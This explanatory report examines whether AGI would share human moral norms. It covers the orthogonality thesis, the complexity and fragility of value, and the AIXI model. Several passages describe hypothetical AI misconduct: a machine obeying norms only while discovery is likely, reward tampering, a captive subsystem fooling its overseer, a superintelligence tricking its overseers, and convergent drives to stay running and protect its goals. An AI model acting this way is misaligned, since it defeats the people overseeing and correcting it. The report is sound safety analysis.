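# Will artificial general intelligence share human moral norms? The orthogonality thesis and its reliance on idealised agents

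## What the claim says and what it rests on

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a machine would share human moral norms, the standards of conduct that people hold each other to, such as not killing and keeping promises. One answer is that it mostly would not. On this view, which this report calls the weak-wiring claim, an AGI's goals will by default be only loosely tied to those norms. The claim's main support is a more abstract idea, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Roughly, the thesis is that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals.

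Definitions of AGI vary. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure this with the test batteries psychologists use on people, giving a score between 0 and 100 per cent. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither offered a definition or a test. This disagreement matters less for the question of moral norms than one might expect, because the definitions all concern what a machine can do and leave open what it would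 try to do.

### A machine with one goal

Ben Goertzel imagined a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. The example is deliberately silly, but it helps to keep the terms apart. He and Luke Muehlhauser argued over it in writing for two months in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a research group on AGI safety. Goertzel was, and still is, better known for trying to build AGI.

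That is the machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. To achieve it, the machine will need energy, factories, considerable knowledge of chemistry and, in its early days, the goodwill of the people who could switch it off. These are instrumental goals, which the machine pursues because they serve the final goal. It has no reason to keep any of them once they stop doing so.

Muehlhauser restated the example with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here the number could be the count of molecules in the right shape. If U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, the machine picks the action with the greatest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. U does not count people, so a universe with no people and one extra Mickey Mouse gets a higher number than an otherwise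 identical universe full of people.

Goertzel usually defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization". Bostrom means something close to both: skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The machine could be brilliant by any of these standards, but Goertzel still felt that its goal was *stupid*, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that "stupid" in this sense was not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it, and Goertzel replied that the definitions might be missing something. This exchange anticipates much of the later debate, because anyone who builds sensible goals into the meaning of "intelligence" can deny the orthogonality thesis by definition. But changing the definition would not make a machine that can take the planet apart any less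 dangerous.

Writers often confuse utility with reward, which is a number that the agent receives as part of what it observes and tries to accumulate. Suppose the builders point a camera at the machine's output, count the Mickey Mouse shapes in the picture and send the machine that count as its reward. More shapes will usually bring more reward, but so will a poster of Mickey Mouse taped over the lens. A machine with the utility function above has no use for the poster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, applies this distinction to AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of the ideal agent AIXI. He writes that its design allows it to care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but that it would not be easy to rework the design so that the agent cared about making diamonds in the world. The distinction also applies to moral norms. A machine that collects reward whenever a human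 judge finds its answer honest is pursuing the judge's verdict, which can be wrong.

### Knowing a norm, obeying it and valuing it

The Mickey Mouse machine could know the norm against killing perfectly well, in the sense that it could state the norm, apply it to hard cases and predict which acts would horrify people. It would have every reason to learn this, since horrified people would try to shut it down. Even opponents of the orthogonality thesis tend to grant the point. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay against the stronger forms of the thesis, concedes that a mind could model human morality perfectly without adopting any of it.

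The machine could also *obey* the norm for reasons of its own. Suppose that killing someone would free enough material for a million extra shapes, but that if people found out, they would shut the machine down and it would lose a billion shapes. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the expected loss is ten million shapes, so the machine leaves the person alone. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is only a hundred thousand, so it kills them. The machine's knowledge and goal are the same in both cases, and only the chance of discovery differs.

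To *value* the norm is to hold it as a final goal. For example, the machine's utility function could subtract a penalty for every killing. If the penalty were worth ten million shapes, the machine would not kill for one million, even if nobody could ever find out, but it would kill for twenty million. "Loosely tied" then roughly means that the norm has no weight of its own in the machine's final goals, or so little that ordinary gains outweigh it. A firmer tie would rule out killing before the machine compared its options. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that motives of roughly this kind, which apply to actions rather than to long-term outcomes, matter most for safety. If he is right, an AGI could be tightly bound by human norms while sharing few human ambitions.

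The weak-wiring claim is about whether machines value norms, so it could be true even if machines know every norm and, for now, break none. This makes it hard to test, because a machine that merely obeys norms and one that values them behave identically when the risk of discovery is 1 per cent.

### The thesis and three ways to read it

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He takes this to mean that an agent could, in principle, be as clever or as dim as one likes and still have "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so one can move up the intelligence axis without moving along the goal axis. The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay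 intelligent for long.

Strictly, the thesis is a claim about what is possible. For example, a highly intelligent mind that wants only Mickey Mouse shapes could exist. Yudkowsky calls this the weak form. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. Stuart Armstrong, who like Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went a little further, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

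A stronger reading is that the Mickey Mouse machine is *no harder to build* than a moral one. This reading comes from Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which says that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty or complication beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could reason just as well. The same argument applies to Mickey Mouse. Morality is presumably at least as hard to work out as the shape of a cartoon mouse, so the moral machine has no advantage. But Yudkowsky's claim concerns the thinking a finished agent has to do, and leaves open which agents a given training method will produce, so it is not quite a claim about building. Bostrom does say that an AI with simple goals would be easier to create than one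 with human-like values, but that is not part of the thesis.

The strongest reading is a prediction that the AGIs people actually build will have goals with little or no connection to their intelligence, and so, most likely, goals that leave morality out. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky states the thesis this strongly, but many readers seem to understand it this way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the name, since people who know some statistics hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". The post describes two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one; in the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment on the second poll may well have tipped off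 later voters, but the results do suggest that people who say they accept the thesis can believe quite different things.

### From the thesis to the weak-wiring claim

The route from the thesis to the weak-wiring claim has more steps than its defenders usually spell out.

1. An AGI could in principle have more or less any final goal, including goals in which moral norms play no part.
2. Greater intelligence, with the knowledge of moral norms that comes with it, does not by itself make an AGI likely to value those norms.
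3. The methods by which people build and train AGIs will usually fail to make them value those norms either.
4. An AGI that starts out without moral norms among its final goals will not acquire them later.
5. Therefore an AGI's final goals will, by default, be only loosely tied to human moral norms.

Only the opening premise states the orthogonality thesis in its possibility reading. The argument needs this premise, because if every sufficiently intelligent mind had to be moral, the conclusion would be false. But the premise falls far short of establishing the conclusion. If every developer wanted a moral machine and knew how to make one, the Mickey Mouse machine would still be possible as a design that nobody used, so the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An outcome is possible even if its chance of happening is one in a billion, whereas the weak-wiring claim needs the chance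 to be high. The "no harder to build" reading is not enough either, because developers who find two machines equally easy to make can make the one they want. Yudkowsky himself lists the possibility of building a nice AI among the things that orthogonality supports.

The thesis implies only that intelligence does not guarantee moral goals. Everitt and colleagues infer from it that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". That is fair if "automatically" means "necessarily", but premise 2 is the stronger claim that intelligence does not even make moral goals *likely*. Criticisms of orthogonality sometimes help the optimist less than they appear to. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is highly unrealistic, since the two evolved together in living things, but the values it refers to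 are those that serve survival and growth. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise expects competition to favour certain goals, but the favoured goal is more intelligence, with no promise of kindness to humans. Both papers could be right about orthogonality without undermining the weak-wiring claim.

Premise 3 is about engineering, and no argument about the space of possible minds can establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore treats the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of giving a machine the values one wants as separate premises of the case for AI risk. The paper also gives a more cautious version of the difficulty, that developers will find it hard to be *confident* of success before they deploy the machine. This version is easier to defend, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody should count on an AGI being moral,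 which is weaker than the prediction that it will not be. That conclusion may still be reason enough to worry.

The weak-wiring claim also depends on what "by default" means. If it means "when nobody tries", the claim is nearly trivial and doesn't describe any leading developer. Companies already train their models to follow instructions and give responsible answers, as CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* explains under "alignment", the field's term for making an AI act in line with human goals and values. The claim is interesting if "by default" means "with the methods that developers now use or are likely to use", including safety training. Even then, predicting catastrophe would require further premises about how powerful the machine becomes and what it does with that power.

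There are four views on these premises. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so intelligence alone would never give the Mickey Mouse machine a conscience. Goertzel objects that machines with limited time and memory differ from ideal reasoners and may be unable to pursue a single fixed goal. Some philosophers maintain that intelligence brings moral insight, and that a mind that fully understood why killing is wrong would be motivated not to kill. Others, with Carlsmith in partial agreement, expect teaching to pass on human values, because a machine that learns from human writing picks up concepts such as honesty early enough for them to shape the goals it later develops.

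## The case that intelligence and values can come apart

Bostrom begins by arguing that people are wrong to picture artificial minds as odd sorts of people. All human minds are close together among the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not know which was whose. Even an intelligent alien would probably resemble people more than an AI would have to, because evolution would have given it some concern with food, injury and offspring, and perhaps a dislike of free-riders if it lived in groups. An AI could lack all of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

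This removes a bad reason to expect a machine to have human values, but it doesn't yet show that a *highly intelligent* machine could lack them. For that, Bostrom relies on what he means by intelligence. To plan, a machine has to predict the results of each available action and then choose among those results. The predictions don't depend on its goals, and better predictions help with any goal, just as a more accurate road map helps both a getaway driver and an ambulance driver.

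Bostrom illustrates the point with a character from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. This man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, even though he will suffer on Tuesday as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to dispute that, because the man could still be superb at planning. Bostrom wants to know what a powerful machine would do, and a machine that philosophers call irrational could still have large effects.

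### Hume, and what follows if he was wrong

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire has to be present as well. If he was right, the Mickey Mouse machine could learn every moral truth and carry on as before. This is one answer to the objection that a very intelligent machine would work out that killing is wrong, and that this belief would stop it.

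Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, so Bostrom offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. In one, the machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs supplied. The Mickey Mouse machine with a penalty for killing is an example, since enough extra shapes outweigh the penalty. This reply is a partial concession, because such a machine has a conscience of sorts and would behave decently when little was at stake. That is not much comfort, though, since the machine would still act against its conscience whenever it had enough to gain.

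Bostrom also raises the possibility that intelligence does not bring the relevant beliefs. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, full understanding might require a faculty that prediction and planning don't need. A machine without that faculty would know the norm against killing without being motivated to follow it. Philosophers who think moral understanding is part of understanding the world will reject this separation.

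His remaining suggestion is that someone might build a highly intelligent system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. A law about how beliefs produce motives would not apply to it. This is the most speculative of his replies, since nobody knows whether such a system could be very intelligent. Still, the thesis survives if any one of the replies is right, so an opponent has to refute Hume and all three replies.

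Yudkowsky borrows a different idea from Hume, that facts don't tell anyone what they ought to do without a premise about what ought to be done. How many paperclips each action would produce is a question of fact, and so is which action would produce the most. A machine that answers only these questions, and then carries out the action with the highest count, never makes a moral judgement. If it took a person apart for materials, it wouldn't be disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it would never have considered the matter. The thesis therefore doesn't require moral relativism, since the machine would kill people for paperclips even if doing so were objectively and obviously wrong.

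### The exceptions

Bostrom describes three limits on his thesis as weak. A simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a clever mind that wants to be stupid might not stay clever. A goal may also count as an agent's own only if it properly guides the agent's decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects that at least two of these limits look strong.

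Even if limits on memory and processing are an exception to the orthogonality thesis, they rule out only unintelligent machines with complex goals. They don't rule out the Mickey Mouse machine, which is highly intelligent and has a goal that can be stated in one sentence. If anything, these limits should worry someone who hopes that a fairly simple machine could start out with human values, which are presumably complex. The desire to be stupid is an even smaller exception, since few people would want to build a machine that had it.

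In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong considers the thesis false if read literally, so he prefers to write the exceptions into it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining final goals. These still include goals about sand, pi, paperclips and Mickey Mouse, so the restriction barely weakens the argument.

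### Goals that people could predict

Even if goals don't depend on intelligence, we may still be able to predict what an AGI will want. The colour of a car doesn't depend on its engine, but anyone who has seen the order form can predict it. Bostrom gives three ways of predicting a superintelligent machine's aims.

The most direct way to predict what an intelligent machine will pursue is to find out what its designers wanted. If they can give it a stable goal of their choosing, it will pursue that goal, and its intelligence will only make it more resourceful in doing so. A machine's goals might also be predictable if it inherits them from a person. Engineers might make a digital mind by copying a particular human brain in great detail, and the copy might keep that person's motives even after they had made it far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could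 corrupt those motives.

Bostrom's third way of predicting a machine's behaviour requires no knowledge of its final goal, because certain instrumental goals serve almost any final one. A machine whose final goal is to calculate more decimals of pi or to make paperclips has reason to stay in operation, protect its goal from alteration, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire more computers. Bostrom predicts only these intermediate aims, since a very intelligent machine may find ways of achieving them that nobody expected.

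These methods support different predictions. Competent designers with decent intentions, or a faithful copy of a decent person, would give us reason to expect a moral machine, and Bostrom accepts that deliberate effort might produce one. But shared instrumental goals make a goal with no moral content dangerous even if it sounds harmless. A machine built to calculate pi may cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more computers. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying people, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom denies that anyone can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, though he does not treat those goals as random.

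### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky tries to show that a strange goal need not make an agent less capable. He imagines aliens who pay people for paperclips. These people would still eat and study science that isn't about paperclips, such as electromagnetism, because they could see that doing so would lead to more paperclips later. The payment gives them a reason to make paperclips but doesn't help them work out how, so he expects an unpaid agent that simply wants paperclips to do at least as well.

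The obvious objection is to the step from the paid agent to the unpaid one. People who make paperclips for money can reflect on their work and find that it makes sense. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips might reflect and find its life pointless, unless a blind spot stopped it from noticing, and that blind spot might make it worse at other things too. Yudkowsky agrees that the strong form of his thesis would be false in that case. He would also count it as evidence against the thesis if a machine's efforts to keep its goal, or to build a successor that shares it, turned out to be especially difficult for every goal except kindness. The strong form is therefore falsifiable, which is to its credit, but the story about aliens can't show that it is right.

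Yudkowsky also requires that the goal be tractable, meaning roughly that someone could make progress on it if the aliens paid enough. This excludes making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. It also excludes making the quantum state of the universe, once digitised and put through a standard scrambling function, come out as zero. He applies the condition to kindness too, saying that the possible designs include nice machines to the extent that a person could say how to be nice if paid a billion dollars.

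Even then, the thesis is only that *at least one* possible agent pursues the goal. It could be true even if a particular kind of machine were unable to want paperclips. But because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all minds, the thesis rules out predictions such as that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, or that any AI told to make paperclips will reconsider and embrace all sapient life.

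This style of argument may prove too much. If there are so many possible minds that some want paperclips, then presumably some believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky concedes that the number of possible minds supports both conclusions equally, and he uses the example of the aliens to separate them. A machine that believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of steel, whereas wanting paperclips causes no such errors. Another reader of his page raises circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A possible mind could have these, but they would hamper it, and the reader suspects that undiscovered theorems show that great intelligence rules out other goals too. Nobody has produced a theorem that rules out wanting paperclips, but it would be rash to assume that the list of exceptions is complete.

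Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a more interesting doubt in the comments on Yudkowsky's page. Yudkowsky had given the thesis a probability of 99 per cent. Christiano called this "clearly crazy" if the thesis requires a paperclip maker to become as efficient as any rival as both grow more sophisticated. If it requires only half that efficiency, he still thought 99 per cent far too high, but would call the thesis at least "very likely". He suggested that keeping a large mind aimed at something in the outside world might take constant effort, because processes inside it that are good at spreading themselves would tend to take over. Agents that only wanted to expand their own influence could skip that effort.

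Christiano thought this was more likely to disadvantage human values than the goal of making paperclips. He also estimated how much a small handicap would matter, using a toy model in which two projects race to take over the world and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5 per cent less productive still has about a 48 per cent chance of being ahead. He called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. His doubts should lower confidence in the strong form, but they don't support the hope that intelligent machines will be moral.

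### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong asks what would have to be true if the thesis were false. He first argues from ideal agents such as AIXI, then turns to machines that people could build, beginning with those of about human ability. He argues that people who can build a human-level AI could give it a goal similar to any that a person has had, and people have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. This is plausible if the AI is a copy of a human brain or closely modelled on one, but less certain if it works differently.

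To go beyond the human range, he imagines someone with a gun to their head, who will file papers, solve equations or put sharks into tanks without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could combine the gunman and the captive in one machine. One part would measure progress towards some goal and punish failure, and the other would be a highly capable system whose main goal is to survive. The machine would then pursue whatever the first part measures.

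The machine would pursue the new goal, but only while the threat worked. The captive part has a reason to fool the measuring part, just as a machine that collects reward has a reason to tape a poster over its camera. Armstrong can say the whole machine has the new goal because, by his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, a frightened hostage has the kidnapper's goals. He suggests that a human-like captive would come to adopt the imposed goals sincerely, as hostages sometimes do, but this is a guess for a machine that isn't human-like.

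He acknowledges that superintelligent machines are the harder case. His main target is the view that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a small set of goals. If that were true, designers who wanted any other goal would have to fail, even if they saw the danger and did everything they could to avoid it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry. He also asks why failed designs should all end up with the same goals, since designers who miss their target might be expected to produce a wider range of goals than they intended. This is a strong point against anyone who expects universal convergence on morality. He admits that it is much weaker against the view that superintelligences cannot have certain large categories of goals.

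He gives two lists of things that someone who denies the thesis must believe about some goal G. The first opens with the claim that no efficient agent with goal G could exist in the real world. It follows that a being with unlimited resources couldn't design one, a human society couldn't do so in a million years, and no training or evolution could produce one. These consequences sound absurd, but they add little evidence, because anyone with good grounds for the opening claim has grounds for them too. The list also includes the claim that a highly motivated society, human or alien, couldn't achieve G at all, which would be odd. But a society that makes paperclips for money shows only that the goal is achievable, and a denier could accept this while insisting that no intelligent mind would want paperclips for their own sake.

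The second list concerns superintelligence. Its most awkward claim for a denier is that nobody could build an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone could, they could connect it to a human-level machine with the Mickey Mouse goal, which would ask the Oracle which of its plans would yield the most shapes and act on the answer. Any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. A denier who expects the Oracle to see what the questions are for and refuse to answer must therefore also hold that nobody could ever use this ability for a different goal. That is hard to believe, and nothing about morality seems to explain why it would be true.

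The other items vary a good deal:

- **A designer with goal G, though able to build a superintelligence, couldn't build one that shares G.** As a description of ordinary engineering trouble this isn't strange at all, since people often fail to give machines the goals they intend. It is strange only if every method must fail, forever.
- **Goal G couldn't arise by accident either.** This is hard to accept if G is simple and designers make many different kinds of mistakes.
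- **A superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful they were.** Plenty of people who accept the orthogonality thesis fear exactly this, so they can't very well call it absurd. Armstrong allows that his argument fails for machines that are fantastically superhuman.
- **A machine would do a job if its owners let it run afterwards, but not if they planned to switch it off.** He imagines bribing a moral machine to serve G for a day, switching it off before it collects, and starting again with a fresh copy. If the copy has no hint of the plan, it must act the same way in both cases. But a denier could say that a superintelligent machine would suspect the trick and refuse every such offer.
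- **Every AI would come to care about the real world for its own sake.** The alternative he has in mind is a machine that cares only about a game and trades advice for favours inside it. Someone who thinks that all intelligent minds become moral already believes this, so it puts no further pressure on them.
- **No trick that anyone could think of would ever control a superintelligence's goals.** This is a catch-all for the rest. It is a very strong claim, though a machine that resisted all control might resist morality as well.

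Armstrong says these arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of machines people could build, but don't prove it. He thinks the main practical lesson for designers is that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. An online draft of *General purpose intelligence* aims only to make opponents argue that a smart machine would be moral, when they might otherwise assume it, and the paper achieves that.

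### Why human values might be a small target

None of this makes an amoral AGI likely. *Complexity of value*, a companion to Yudkowsky's page on the reference site Arbital, treats the likelihood as a separate matter. If a few lines of code could capture everything worth wanting, a good machine might be easy to build even though bad ones were possible, but the page claims that no code that short could capture it all.

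In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) make this case by imagining an immensely powerful genie that takes instructions literally. It will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles someone gives it, throughout the universe and forever. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best moment. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it has to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground than to build a utopia for people whose desires conflict. A rule against harming humans would need a definition of "harm", and defining it as pain leads to the same kind of problem as maximising pleasure.

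Muehlhauser and Helm don't claim to have tested every moral theory, and they name many that they leave out. They also give another reason for thinking that people can't just write their values down. In one experiment, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. One praised the woman's smile, though he had picked a solemn face. This is good evidence that people misreport their own preferences, but weaker evidence that those preferences are complex, since people could also be unaware of a simple preference. Muehlhauser and Helm even raise the possibility that each person has something like a consistent utility function in one part of the brain, with cruder systems interfering with it.

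Arbital argues for the complexity of values more directly, using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another. A machine that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if that was the best way it had to make them happier. With enough power, it would instead keep brains in a state of maximum happiness and disregard freedom. Arbital says factual knowledge is different, because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work both for finding fruit and for predicting the movements of the planets. If no similar set of principles underlies values, a machine could get a hundred moral problems right and the next one badly wrong.

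The page also offers a mathematical reason to doubt that values have a short description, though it is weaker evidence than Frankena's list. Most strings of 1,000 bytes can't be compressed at all, because there are far too few shorter strings to describe them all. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes and only 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so at most about one in 2^80 could have its own 990-byte description. But this argument applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not, and things that come from an orderly process, such as photographs, often compress very well.

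Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a nearly correct description of human values would not give a nearly ideal future, which would make the complexity of those values dangerous. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares the problem to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. A machine that had every human value except the love of novelty might find the single best experience and have people repeat it for eternity. *In Praise of Boredom*, also by Yudkowsky, argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value.

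In the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, he compares the hope that a machine will happen upon good values to a lottery ticket: "big space, small target, poor aim". The orthogonality thesis implies that the space of possible goals is big, and the complexity and fragility of value imply that the target is small. Neither shows that the aim is poor. Good aim can hit a small target, so the expectation that machines will miss good values still depends on how people make them and how well they do it.

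Arbital's definition of complexity is demanding because it concerns a machine that must be complete from the start and can't learn anything more from people. The page says that writing out what counts as worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard as writing a rule that picks out pictures of cats, which it describes as impossible. But machines did learn to recognise cats from examples, without anyone writing the rule. Arbital answers that examples of good conduct may leave some crucial details open. Muehlhauser and Helm make the same point with an old story about an army neural network that seemed to spot tanks in a forest, until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy ones. So the argument is strong against goals that programmers write by hand, but for goals that a machine learns, it depends on the further claim that the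 gaps will be serious and that nobody will find them in time.

The fragility argument also assumes that one machine pursues one set of values to the extreme. A participant in the same discussion points out that this would require an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. People's values also differ, so if a small error is enough to ruin the future, one person's values might ruin it by another person's standards. Either people should fear each other almost as much as they fear machines, or values can tolerate more error than the telephone number analogy suggests.

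Finally, most of the argument is about what would make a whole future good, which is a much broader question than whether a machine would keep moral norms. A machine with no sense of humour and no love of novelty could still refuse to kill. Muehlhauser and Helm would answer that "do not kill" is itself hard to define, and a comment on Arbital's page gives the example of a machine that has to paint every car pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars. Even simple instructions rely on limits that nobody states. But a machine needs to get much less right to keep those limits than to design a future worth having. The complexity of human values is therefore better evidence that a machine would fail to design such a future than that it would fail to keep those limits.

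## AIXI, the ideal agent that accepts any goal

Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis separates a machine's predictions from its choice among the predicted results. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, expresses that separation as a formula. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the agent's beliefs. Hutter wanted to know what the best decisions would be if computing power were unlimited. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that this question is not trivial. A computer with unlimited power could easily play perfect chess by trying every line of play, but somebody would still have to state exactly what the problem is before it could drive a car.

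### Programs as guesses about the world

AIXI runs for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The reward can be zero almost all the time. In chess, for example, it could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after all other moves. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it has to guess how its actions lead to observations and rewards.

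Each of AIXI's guesses about its environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if right. If the coins are fair, guessing one head is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, guessing two heads is right 81 per cent of the time. A player who keeps count of the results will eventually find out which kind of coins are being used.

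AIXI considers every program that a computer could run. After each cycle it drops the programs whose output differs from what happened, and this is the only learning it does. It never narrows them to one, because infinitely many programs match any finite record but make different predictions about what comes next. If the record is of coin tosses, for example, one program predicts that the coins will keep behaving as they always have, and another that they will all land on their edges from the thousandth toss.

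To choose among them, AIXI gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 12-bit program has a quarter of that. The weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. This rule is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend it with the intelligence-test question "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" Nearly everyone chooses the simpler rule and says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, and then gives 58.

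Simple guesses can still be wrong. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Answering yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots them. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because they judge a choice by how likely it was to succeed given what the agent knew. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. This disagreement matters a great deal because the weights based on the razor determine what AIXI expects in situations its experience doesn't cover.

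### Planning and the full formula

If AIXI had only one cycle left, it would choose the action with the highest weighted average reward. For each action, it would multiply the reward that each remaining program prints by that program's weight and add up the results. With more cycles left, it also has to account for what it will learn along the way.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind either the left or the right door, and the agent considers both equally likely. It can open a door now, or look through a window first and open one afterwards. Any plan that fixes both moves in advance, such as "look, then open the left door", wins half the time, while looking and then opening whichever door has the prize wins every time. So AIXI has to work out its best later action separately for each possible first observation.

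Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this into one line:

```
aₖ  =  arg max   Σ    …   max    Σ     (rₖ + … + rₘ)     Σ    2^(−ℓ(q))
           aₖ   oₖrₖ      aₘ    oₘrₘ                     q
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is the present cycle and m is the last one.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- "max" finds the highest value that any action could give, and "arg max" picks the action that gives it.
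- Σ adds up over all the possibilities written beneath it.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- The last Σ includes q only if U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition means that when U runs q on the agent's actions, it prints exactly those observations and rewards, from the first cycle to the last.

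The calculation starts at the right-hand end, where the last sum gives the weight of one complete possible future. AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward in that future. It then works back from cycle m to the present, averaging over what it might observe and choosing the best action at each step. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the past drop out of the last sum. The weights don't need to add up to 1, because scaling them would change every action's score by the same factor.

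### The same beliefs with different goals

Suppose an agent has one move left and must press button A or button B. Only two programs still fit its experience, one in which the buttons' wiring is straight and one in which it is crossed. With straight wiring, A makes 3 paperclips and B provides 2 units of help, such as meals for hungry people. With crossed wiring, A provides 5 units of help and B makes 4 paperclips. The program for straight wiring is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1.

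| | Straight wiring (0.8) | Crossed wiring (0.2) | Expected paperclips | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | 3 paperclips | 5 units of help | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Button B | 2 units of help | 4 paperclips | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

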